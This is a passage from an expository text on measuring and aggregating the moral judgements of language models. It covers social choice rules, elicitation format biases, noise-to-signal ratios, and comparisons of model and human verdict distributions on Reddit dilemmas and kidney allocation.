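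The rule can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose 95 people give 9 to a reply that backs the sister and five give it 3, while all 100 give 4 to an evasive reply saying that only she can decide. The mean ratings are 8.7 and 4, but maximin picks the evasive reply because its lowest rating is higher. As a result, 95 people lose five points each so that five people can gain one point each. A model trained this way might learn to give evasive replies.

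Somebody also has to define the groups. The worst-off group may differ depending on whether raters are divided by religion, age or country. Smaller groups have less reliable scores, and if each person counts as a group, a single extreme rater can veto almost anything. The four people who approved of locking the brother in a cellar would then have as much influence as the other 96. Groups can also gain by exaggerating how badly they would fare. Dividing people by background requires personal information, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that privacy risks remain even with pseudonyms.

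One compromise is to choose the option with the highest mean score among those that no group scores below some floor. The reply that backs the sister would be allowed with a floor of 3 but not with a floor of 4. This limits the sacrifice on each side, but choosing the floor is itself a judgement about how much a minority should have to accept.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue in the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should make such choices deliberately, using social choice theory. Developers who train on many people's feedback already combine it by some rule, even if they haven't thought about which one. Conitzer and colleagues want them to consider who should give feedback, what form it should take, how to combine it and what to do with the result. Social choice theorists have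 spent decades working out which rules have which faults, and developers should draw on that work rather than rediscover the faults after a model has reached millions of users.

For example, a near-duplicate option can change the winner. If a clumsier wording of lending with conditions replaces lending freely in the ranking of three options, the 60 still put refusing first, the 40 still put it last, and everyone prefers the better wording to the worse one. The points are again 120 for refusing, 140 for lending with conditions and 40 for the third option. Lending with conditions now beats refusing only because it appears on the list twice. An election official can usually keep a candidate from standing twice, but a language model can produce a dozen paraphrases of one reply in seconds. Voting theorists have designed rules that resist such clones, and a developer who knows that the reward model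 behaves like a Borda count has a reason to consider those rules.

Social choice theory shows which combinations of properties an aggregation rule can have, but not which properties matter most. It also usually takes the voters and the options as given, whereas a general assistant has no agreed electorate and an unlimited number of possible replies. Neither limitation is a reason to leave the rule unstated. If a developer announced that its assistant's moral advice came from a Borda count over a few thousand paid annotators in five countries, people in other countries would at least know how the advice was produced and could object to specific choices.

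## Asking a model for its moral judgements

A model's verdict on the loan depends partly on the wording and layout of the question. Researchers call the procedure for getting a verdict *elicitation*, which covers the wording, the answer format and the number of repeats. Much of the current method goes back to two studies. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) showed how to turn a model's text into a probability for each verdict. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers models give when researchers force them to answer with those they give when they write freely.

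### Choosing an answer format

In a forced choice, the researcher gives the model two verdicts and tells it to pick one. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used a strict version, which presented two situations in each prompt, asked the model which was morally worse and told it to reply with only a number. Such replies need no interpretation, and a researcher can compare them directly with the 60–40 split among people.

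However, a forced choice hides what the model would otherwise have said. In January 2024 Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options without insisting on one, four models gave no valid answers and another gave only one. Even the most compliant model gave invalid answers about a quarter of the time. Of 100 invalid replies the team read, only 6% were refusals, while 63% argued for both sides. An Overton-pluralistic model ought to reply this way, so forcing a choice removes evidence of one kind of pluralism.

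Offering more answers recovers some of what a two-way choice leaves out. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked what they preferred, and these made up between 48.2% and 100% of answers, depending on the model. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to two-way dilemmas, and some closed models then chose the compromise about half the time. A model that always tells the sister to refuse when the only alternative is lending might switch if she could pay the landlord instead.

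A rating scale records how strongly a model approves or disapproves and allows answers in between, but models also respond to the numbers themselves. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) used a seven-point scale whose instructions mentioned only 1, 4 and 7, and found that different versions of the instructions produced different ratings. It therefore listed all seven numbers, asked again with the scale reversed, and averaged the results. If a model rates the refusal 5 on both the normal and the reversed scale, the second 5 is equivalent to a 3 on the normal scale, so the average is a neutral 4. The model appeared to approve of the refusal only because it tends to choose the number 5.

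Free text is closest to what users see, but researchers have to sort the replies into verdicts. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this, and its labels matched human labels on at least 99% of a sample of 200. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in a blog post or similar text, and compared the results with forced choices on the same 62 propositions. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any proposition. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so at least one of the formats must have pushed the answers in one direction.

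The right format depends on the purpose. A comparison with survey data should probably use the survey's own format, and a claim about the advice the sister would get should be based on free-text answers. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people use them and limiting claims to the setting tested.

### Reading probabilities or counting answers

A model can express one verdict in many ways, such as "acceptable", "she was right to refuse" or just "B". Scherrer and colleagues therefore define the probability of a verdict *a* on a case *x* as the total probability of all the texts *s* that express it:

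P(*a* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*s* expresses *a*</sub> P(*s* | *x*).

Nobody can list every such text, but there are two workable shortcuts. One is to make the model answer with a letter and read the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. A single run gives the exact split, including options too rare to appear in a small sample. But some companies do not reveal these probabilities. The method is also less suited to models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning, and one run shows only one line of reasoning.

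The other shortcut is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, which works with any model but needs many runs. If the true probability of "acceptable" is *p*, the share observed in *n* independent runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.6, this is 0.15 with ten runs and 0.05 with 100. Ten runs can't distinguish a 60–40 model from a 50–50 one, and estimating *p* to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 370 runs.

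Testing a model for distributional pluralism requires a temperature above zero, so that its answers can vary. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes results easier to reproduce and can show what a model tends to say first, but hides how much its answers would otherwise vary.

### Order, labels and wording

Scherrer and colleagues asked models about each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with both orders of the options. They ran each form five or ten times and averaged the results. The average alone can mislead. Suppose one model calls the sister's refusal acceptable whenever that option comes first and unacceptable whenever it comes second, while another gives each answer half the time regardless of order. Both average 50%, but only the second model's average reflects uncertainty about the refusal.

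Entropy distinguishes the two cases. The entropy of a set of answer probabilities is *H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. In any single form, the first model has an entropy of 0 and the second an entropy of 1. Researchers can tell sensitivity to layout from real indecision by computing entropy for each form separately and also measuring how much the answers differ between forms.

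Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models this way, on 687 scenarios with a clear answer and 680 without one. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But several of the larger commercial models, including GPT-4, preferred one action in the ambiguous cases, with an average split of about 80–20. Some of the smallest models were certain of their answer to each form of a question but changed it between forms. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

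The labels on the options can affect a model's choice as much as their order. An earlier study by Takemoto had presented several models with Moral Machine crashes, labelling the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", and reported whom the models would spare. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the result for Llama 2. When they renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", the model's choices changed, often to the opposite. They also found that the original scenarios did not spread the victims' characteristics evenly over the two labels. If the larger group survives in Case 1 in 70% of the questions, a model that always answers "Case 1" will seem to favour saving more lives. With balanced scenarios, some apparent preferences disappeared. The models did much better on questions that posed no dilemma, answering them accurately across different prompts.

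Newer models still have such biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million runs. A model that approves of the sister's refusal should answer yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?". Let *p*<sub>+</sub> be the probability that the model sides with her when "yes" is the answer that does so, and *p*<sub>−</sub> the probability when "no" is. Then

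*z* = *p*<sub>+</sub> + *p*<sub>−</sub> − 1 and *b* = *p*<sub>+</sub> − *p*<sub>−</sub>,

where *z* estimates the model's stance and *b* measures the pull of the answer format. If a model sides with the sister in 50% of runs on the first question and 90% on the second, *z* is 0.4, which corresponds to 70% support, and *b* is −0.4, a pull towards "no".

Every configuration that Huang tested showed some bias from the format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest, at −0.91 out of a possible −1. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and the rest from a bias towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off seemed almost free of bias, at −0.08. But a check that only swaps "yes" and "no" would have missed a bias that appeared when Huang replaced those words with neutral labels such as A and B. Luna then leaned by 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed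 the question, so it tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed.

Huang's other two methods gave more consistent results. Ratings on 24 equivalent scales typically varied by about 0.14 on a range from −1 to 1, far less than the worst yes-or-no bias. Huang also let the models state a decision in free text and had a second model sort the decisions into verdicts. These verdicts correlated well with the ratings (median 0.87). So frontier models of mid-2026 give fairly stable answers to these dilemmas if the researcher does not rely on a single yes-or-no question.

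Averaging over question forms also has drawbacks. As Scherrer and colleagues point out, nobody knows how often users ask in each form, so the analyst has to choose the weights. Users also see the answer to the question they asked, not the average. If the sister gets a different verdict when she writes "Was I wrong to refuse?" instead of "Was I right to refuse?", the results should include that difference.

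### What to do with refusals

Scherrer and colleagues found that some models declined to answer questions about a few scenarios, and instructed the models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. They excluded any answers that were still invalid. If a question form produced no valid answers, they entered a probability of 0.5, so a model that refused to answer looks the same as one split evenly between the two options.

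Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international value surveys, wording each question 30 ways, and treated refusals as missing data. Llama 3.1 8B refused under every wording to rate how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are. AceGPT-7B, an Arabic-focused model, never answered the question about national pride. Refusals are therefore not random, and they tend to remove the questions on which cultures differ most. A researcher who reports only the remaining answers will describe how the model responds to less controversial questions.

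### Measuring the noise

Format effects matter most when a researcher hopes to detect a small difference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared them with differences between countries. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 survey questions, and varied the format by reversing the answer scale or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. The average shift often exceeded the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale, but it is enough to make a model's answers look like those of a different country.

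Khan and colleagues also had the models choose between job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. The models' average preference between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, when they were asked for reasons before the rating. Many current models reason before answering, so a result from a test with reasoning off may not apply to them.

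A model's resemblance to a country on a few issues is weak evidence that it resembles that country on others. Groupings of countries based on one or two cultural dimensions matched groupings based on all six barely better than chance. This was as true of the human data as of the models, so it is a problem with small questionnaires more than with models. Steering models towards a particular country's views also worked poorly. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a given country, the distance between model and human answers was on average 6.14 times the distance between the answers of two countries. An automatic search for better prompts reduced this ratio to 1.94.

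Nguyen and Ahmad turned the comparison of noise with real differences into a formula. For a model *m* and a question *q*, the noise-to-signal ratio is

NSR(*m*, *q*) = (σ<sub>seed</sub>(*m*, *q*) + σ<sub>prompt</sub>(*m*, *q*)) / σ<sub>culture</sub>(*q*).

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much the model's answers vary over ten runs of one prompt, and the second measures how much they vary over the 30 wordings. The denominator measures how much the 12 models' average answers differ. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

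When asked to rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B had a σ<sub>seed</sub> of 0.88 and a σ<sub>prompt</sub> of 2.05, while σ<sub>culture</sub> was 1.46. The ratio is (0.88 + 2.05)/1.46 = 2.01, so a single answer from this model is weak evidence of how it differs from the other models. Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because of refusals. Of the other 117, 49 had a ratio above 1, and the median was 0.87. Larger models were not necessarily more stable, since GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two.

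The count of 49 is somewhat too high, because independent sources of noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives 1.53 for the Qwen example instead of 2.01 and would bring some of the borderline pairs below 1. The signal also depends on which models are in the study. If all 12 gave nearly the same answer, σ<sub>culture</sub> would be close to zero, and even a tiny variation in one model's answers would count as failure. An unstable model can also have a low ratio if the other models differ widely, as they did on homosexuality. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio there was only 0.57, even though 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer.

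Rewording a question can also change which question is noisiest. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B often refused the survey's original question, "How important is God in your life?". The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, its ratio fell to 0.95 and the question about abortion became the noisiest.

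### Irrelevant details

Psychologists have reported that smells and noise can affect how people treat each other. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in models by adding a short story, such as an account of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before an otherwise unchanged moral question. They used 30 stories and 30 images, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative examples, and tested three small open models and GPT-4.1 on the stories.

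In Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios, the stories changed the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In the clear scenarios, Llama 3.2 3B was 30 points less likely to choose the moral action with a negative story than with no story. Compared with neutral stories, however, negative ones lowered that probability by at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a story, whatever its mood. Mood mattered more when the models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call an act wrong with a negative story than with no story, and 53 points more likely than with a neutral one.

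The philosopher Seth Lazar's research group reports a finding that seems to point the other way, namely that distractors barely disturb which moral features of a case models notice. Both results can be true, because noticing a consideration is different from weighing it. With or without the foul smell, a model may mention the gambling, the unpaid loan and the family tie, and still give the family tie slightly less weight after the smell. If the considerations were balanced, so that "acceptable" had a probability of 50%, adding 0.5 to its log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) raises the probability to 62%. If it started at 95%, the same change raises it only to 97%. This would explain why Shaw and colleagues mostly found larger shifts in the ambiguous scenarios. Their own data also contain both patterns. On long personal disputes from Reddit, distractors moved the probability of some verdicts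 by up to 28 points, but the moral values that the models cited in their reasons did not vary significantly. (Whether noticing the right features amounts to moral competence is a further question.)

### Standing in for human participants

A model can pass all these tests by giving the same answer each time, so one that called everything unacceptable would pass. Researchers also need to know whether a model's verdicts change when the morally relevant facts change.

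This matters for a proposal to use models in place of people in psychological studies. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with the average human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. Many took this as a sign that models could replace participants, at least in structured tasks or for testing study materials. But a correlation between averages doesn't show how much people disagree about each scenario, and the scenarios may have been in the model's training data.

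In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). So did GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

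| | Average change in rating after rewording | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, altered scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People's average rating of a campaign to free prisoners fell from 2.6 to −1.35 when "wrongfully convicted" became "rightfully convicted", while GPT-4o-mini's rating went from 3.86 to 3.81. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that researchers should check a model against human answers in every new application.

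The fall in the correlations somewhat exaggerates the failure. People's average rating of every original scenario was at least 1.9 points from neutral, so a model could score highly just by telling kindness from cruelty. Many of the altered scenarios fell near the middle of the scale, where matching people's ratings is harder. Some altered sentences also look as if they contain typing errors, which a model might silently correct even though the instructions said that odd words were not mistakes. Neither point explains the answer about the prisoners. The models are old, and better ones may well notice the difference between "shame" and "shave". Even so, a high correlation on familiar scenarios does not show how a model will respond to new ones, and psychologists mostly run experiments to learn about new scenarios.

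### Do models have ordered preferences?

Some researchers have found much more order than this. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) examined 39 models' answers to ethically complex scenarios and reported structured moral principles that the models partly shared. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 510. A utility function, which gives each outcome a single score, fitted the choices well. The preferences were transitive and stable when questions were repeated, and more capable models were more consistent. Among the disturbing results, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

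Khan and colleagues used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored equally. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted utilities. Post-training may have taught GPT-4o to say that lives are equal, and the unequal pattern could still return in a task where the model has to choose, such as dividing up scarce medicine. But a study of forced choices can't show that the model has the same preference when it can stay neutral.

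*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested the claim of coherence more directly. It starts from the point that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and predicting new choices is harder. The team wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of statements from the 2025 list, so that each statement became a ladder of seven. A model that chooses paying a struggling relative's rent for a month over finding a stranger's lost dog should also choose paying the rent for a year. The team compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, 20 times each and in both orders. A model passed on a given ladder and comparison if its rate of choosing the ladder statement never fell from one step to the next stronger one.

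On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of these sequences passed. The best result was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, and the worst was 10.1%, from a model without post-training. Yet when the models compared the steps of a ladder directly with each other, they picked the higher step 97% of the time. They evidently recognised which version was better, but often failed to apply this when comparing the versions with something else. Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family were not consistently more coherent. Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

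The test is strict in that one small dip fails a whole sequence, even if the rest rises steadily, and a bias towards the first option can cause such a dip. On a softer measure the models did well, with the closest rising curve explaining 93% of the variation on average. But the test is also lenient, because a completely flat sequence passes, so a model can score well even if its choices don't depend on how good the ladder statement is. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from step to step and showed a reliable trend in only 58% of sequences, the lowest share of any configuration.

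Mazeika and colleagues were therefore right that models' choices are far from random, but a single scale of value describes them only roughly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which included Moral Machine cases, suggests that several rankings describe such choices better than one. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the contradictions reflect disagreement in the training text, and coherence was lowest on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree a great deal. But disagreement alone would not produce these reversals. If 100 people all prefer more of something to less, the number who choose it can't fall as the amount rises, however differently they value it. A faithful mixture of human views would fail the test only where people disagree about which end of the ladder is better. That is possible for religion, and a language model, rather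 than a sample of people, made the final checks on the order of the steps.

### A short protocol

Someone who wants to know how a model judges the loan could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the claim to be tested, such as "this model sides with the sister when an adult asks in English". Fix the prompts and the analysis before running anything, and record the model version, date, temperature and reasoning setting.
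2. Choose the format that matches the claim. If it is a forced choice, add "it depends" as an option, and collect some free-text answers as a check.
3. Write five paraphrases of the question. Combine them with both orders of the options, two sets of labels, and both the question and its opposite ("Was she right?" and "Was she wrong?"). This gives 40 forms.
4. Run each form ten times, in a new conversation each time and at the temperature users get. The 400 answers give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for a 60–40 split, and more if the forms disagree.
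5. Add a detail that should make no difference, such as the weather, and in a separate version one that should, such as the brother having repaid the first loan.
6. Record refusals, two-sided answers and unclear answers separately, and never convert them into verdicts.
7. Report the results for each form as well as the average. If swapping the order or the labels reverses the majority verdict, report that the model has no stable verdict on the case.
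8. Repeat the test when the developer updates the model.

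## Comparing the spread of human and model judgements

Suppose 60% of people call the sister's refusal acceptable, and a model does so in 95% of runs. A test that compares only majority verdicts would show perfect agreement, because both majorities take her side. To test for distributional pluralism, researchers have to measure the gap between the two percentages and know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

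### Distance and spread

The simplest measure is the absolute difference between the shares, which is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. This means 35 of every 100 model answers would have to change to match the human share.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. It is 0.97 bits for the people and 0.29 bits for the model, so the model's answers are much more concentrated. But entropy does not show which answer is more popular. A model that sided with the sister 40% of the time would have the same entropy as the people, even though it disagreed with their majority.

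The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two distributions directly. If *P* is the people's distribution, *Q* the model's and *M* the average of the two, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2.

Here *M* puts 77.5% on "acceptable" and has an entropy of 0.77 bits, so the divergence is 0.77 − (0.97 + 0.29)/2 = 0.14 bits. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no answer in common. An older, related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people to model, is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give, so it is poorly suited to models that always give the same verdict.

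| Model's share of "acceptable" (people: 60%) | Absolute difference | Model's entropy, in bits (people: 0.97) | Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The models at 95% and 25% differ from the people by the same absolute amount. The divergence is larger for the model at 95% because only 5% is left for the other answer.

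None of these measures accounts for the order of the answers, which matters for rating scales. Suppose everyone rates the refusal 5 on a scale from 1 (wholly wrong) to 7 (wholly acceptable), one model always answers 6 and another always answers 1. Neither model shares an answer with the people, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 bit for both, although the first model is closer. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average number of steps by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second. It can also be large when the means are equal. If half the people answer 1 and half answer 7, a model that always answers 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 3. The measure treats all steps on the scale as equally large and is meaningful only for ordered answers. With only two answers, it equals the absolute difference.

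### How much difference chance produces

Two groups drawn from the same population seldom split identically. If *n* people in each group answer, and a fraction *p* of the population says "acceptable", the average absolute difference between the groups is roughly

√(2/π) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a 60–40 population and groups of 32, the average difference between two groups is 0.80 × 0.122, or about 0.10. A model whose answers matched the population's 60–40 split perfectly would therefore still differ from a sample of 32 people by about 0.10 on average if it answered 32 times. With 320 answers on each side, the average difference drops to 0.03.

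With enough human answers, researchers can measure this floor directly by setting aside a second human sample the same size as the model's. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), the book-review study *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) used held-out human samples of equal size in its comparisons. Without some estimate of the floor, researchers can't tell whether a gap of 0.12 is a failure or close to the best possible result.

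### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of how people and models divide on everyday moral questions. The team collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 684,360 direct replies, each containing a verdict and usually a reason. They kept only the 98.6% of replies that judged the narrator simply right or wrong, excluding other verdicts, such as that everyone or nobody was at fault.

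Russo and colleagues worried that models would flatter the narrator or have memorized the original threads, so they had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's characteristic language. They then asked it three times whether the result still resembled a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of stories that it never flagged. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

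Ten models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen families judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The team also tried giving the model a different age and gender for each run, and tried giving it an age, gender and political leaning inferred from commenters' activity elsewhere on Reddit. In another variant, called the "council", a randomly chosen model answered each time.

The average absolute difference from the human split was 0.22 for the council, about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. The personas did no better than plain GPT prompts, with differences of 0.27 and 0.29. Raising GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 0 to 1 reduced its difference from 0.34 to 0.25.

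A model could get an overall score of 0.25 either by always giving the majority verdict or by splitting its answers 50–50 on every dilemma. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of human agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%. A model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by about 0.45 in the most divided band and 0.05 in the most united one, for an average of 0.25. Splitting every answer 50–50 would reverse those errors, so the average would also be 0.25 before sampling noise.

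Models' judgements were close to people's where people agreed, but in the most divided band of dilemmas the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. Both gaps are well above the floor of 0.10 and much closer to the majority-follower's gap than to the coin's. Even the best models often settled on one verdict where the commenters were split.

The models' reasons were also less varied. Russo and colleagues used Value Kaleidoscope, a system that extracts values from text, to sort the values in all the rationales into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2%. Nine values were on both lists, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The contrast was smaller within single dilemmas, where normalised entropy, a measure of variety from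 0 to 1, averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. So the 81.6% is partly due to models using the same few values across dilemmas. Style may also explain some of it, because the researchers asked every model for a concise explanation, while commenters wrote however they liked.

### What the forum and the filtering do to the result

Commenters on this forum volunteer to judge strangers, write in English and are probably mostly from Western countries. They can read earlier comments first, so 32 replies are not independent of one another. The human split describes people who chose to comment on a particular thread, and a representative survey might find a different split.

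Filtering makes the dilemmas less typical too. The final set contains the stories that were least recognisable to one model, with almost equal numbers of dilemmas in each band of agreement, which presumably doesn't match the questions people usually ask. If most everyday questions have an obvious answer, models will match people more often in practice than they do on average in this set.

A more serious problem is that people judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings. Russo and colleagues checked the rewriting by asking 100 participants factual questions about either the original or the new version, and agreement was between 86% and 92%. But the participants did not give moral verdicts. A retelling could preserve who refused to pay for what and still omit the rude remark that turned commenters against the narrator. It can also make it unclear whose behaviour is being judged.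 In one published example, a young cashier is written up by her sister, who is also her supervisor, and the question in the prompt is about "the main actor", which could mean either sister. Some of the gap may therefore come from people and models judging different things. Asking a new group of people for verdicts on the retellings would show how much.

The rewriting did reduce a mismatch between models and commenters. On the original posts, models matched commenters well when more than 90% supported the narrator (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12) but badly when more than 90% condemned the narrator (above 0.35). After rewriting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. The sister, however, would describe the loan in her own words and from her own side, so the main results may understate how often a model would tell her she was right.

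The published paper reports that 63% of comments found the narrator at fault and 27% did not. In the preprint, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported the reverse, with 27% finding the narrator at fault and 63% not. Neither version explains the missing 10%. The preprint also reports that models usually defaulted to "acceptable" on dilemmas that divided people. This default matches the forum's general tendency if the preprint's figures are right, but goes against it if the published ones are.

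### Sampling values to narrow the gap

Russo and colleagues then tried to widen the range of the models' answers with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It starts from how often people mention each of the 60 values in their rationales and adjusts these frequencies for the dilemma's topic. For each run, it draws a small set of weighted values and prompts the model to judge according to that profile. For the loan, one run might emphasise family and compassion, and another responsibility and self-reliance. The prompt doesn't include how people voted on the dilemma.

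The average gap fell from 0.22 for the council to 0.08. The share of mentions that went to the ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, and the entropy of values within a dilemma rose from 0.46 to 0.52. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, did not improve on the earlier baselines.

These results look almost too good. The sampling floor averages about 0.08 across the five bands, so the method would be performing like a second group of commenters. In the most divided band, the reported gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05, which is below the floor. Even a model whose underlying probability exactly equalled the recorded human share would miss it by about 0.07 with 32 independent runs, and would need about 63 runs to reduce the gap to 0.05. Perhaps the calculation averaged over dilemmas in a way that let errors cancel, but the paper does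 not discuss this.

The method also had an advantage on these dilemmas because the value frequencies and the evidence for its main setting came from the same dataset. That setting controls how far each topic may depart from the overall frequencies. The gap was 0.08 at the chosen value of 10, but 0.137 at 5 and 0.116 at 20. In a fairer test on 300 new dilemmas from the forum, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.11. That is still a large improvement, although the new dilemmas come from the same community.

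A user who asks once sees only one of these sampled verdicts, so the team merged several profiles into a single answer and asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary answer on five dilemmas each. Participants rated the merged answers as more pluralistic, at 4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale. Overall, they preferred the merged answers in 258 of 500 comparisons (51.6%). The paper reports this preference as statistically significant, but a split this small could easily occur by chance.

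### Choosing who gets a kidney

In the loan case, a model could in principle say that both sides have a point, but dilemmas about scarce resources force a decision that people sometimes prefer not to make. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. Human participants had already answered the same questions in earlier studies.

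One experiment asked which patient should come first in each of 14 pairs who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Each model went through the series 60 times at temperature 1. People chose against their own majority in 17.31% of answers. The figure for the models ranged from 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). Most models agreed with people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first, but they often departed from the human majority on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer dependants.

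The models also weighed the attributes more rigidly than people did. In a set of 28 comparisons, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits, while Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People generally put age first too, but might still pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. In another set, models made the same choices as people when one patient was better placed in every respect. Among the pairs that had divided people, most models had some on which they consistently chose the patient the majority had rejected.

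Such consistency need not reflect a settled view. When Dickerson and colleagues shuffled the questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preferred patient in 43% of the pairs, mostly where the patients had different numbers of dependants. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its preference in this or two similar checks. Several models also reversed their choice on the same two pairs whenever the temperature was 0 or 2 instead of 1. GPT-4o switched from always choosing one patient to always choosing the other. Changing the temperature doesn't alter which token is most likely, so something else may have differed between the runs.

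The team then added the option to flip a coin. People used it in most of the scenarios, and models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "I need more information" or similar wording made little difference overall. People may have several reasons for choosing the coin flip. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article by Fetzer (2026), Hosseini suggests that people may be indecisive because "they don't want to accept agency". Someone who flips the coin for that reason may have a clear opinion about which patient should live, and may differ from a model that never flips only in being uncomfortable with making the choice.

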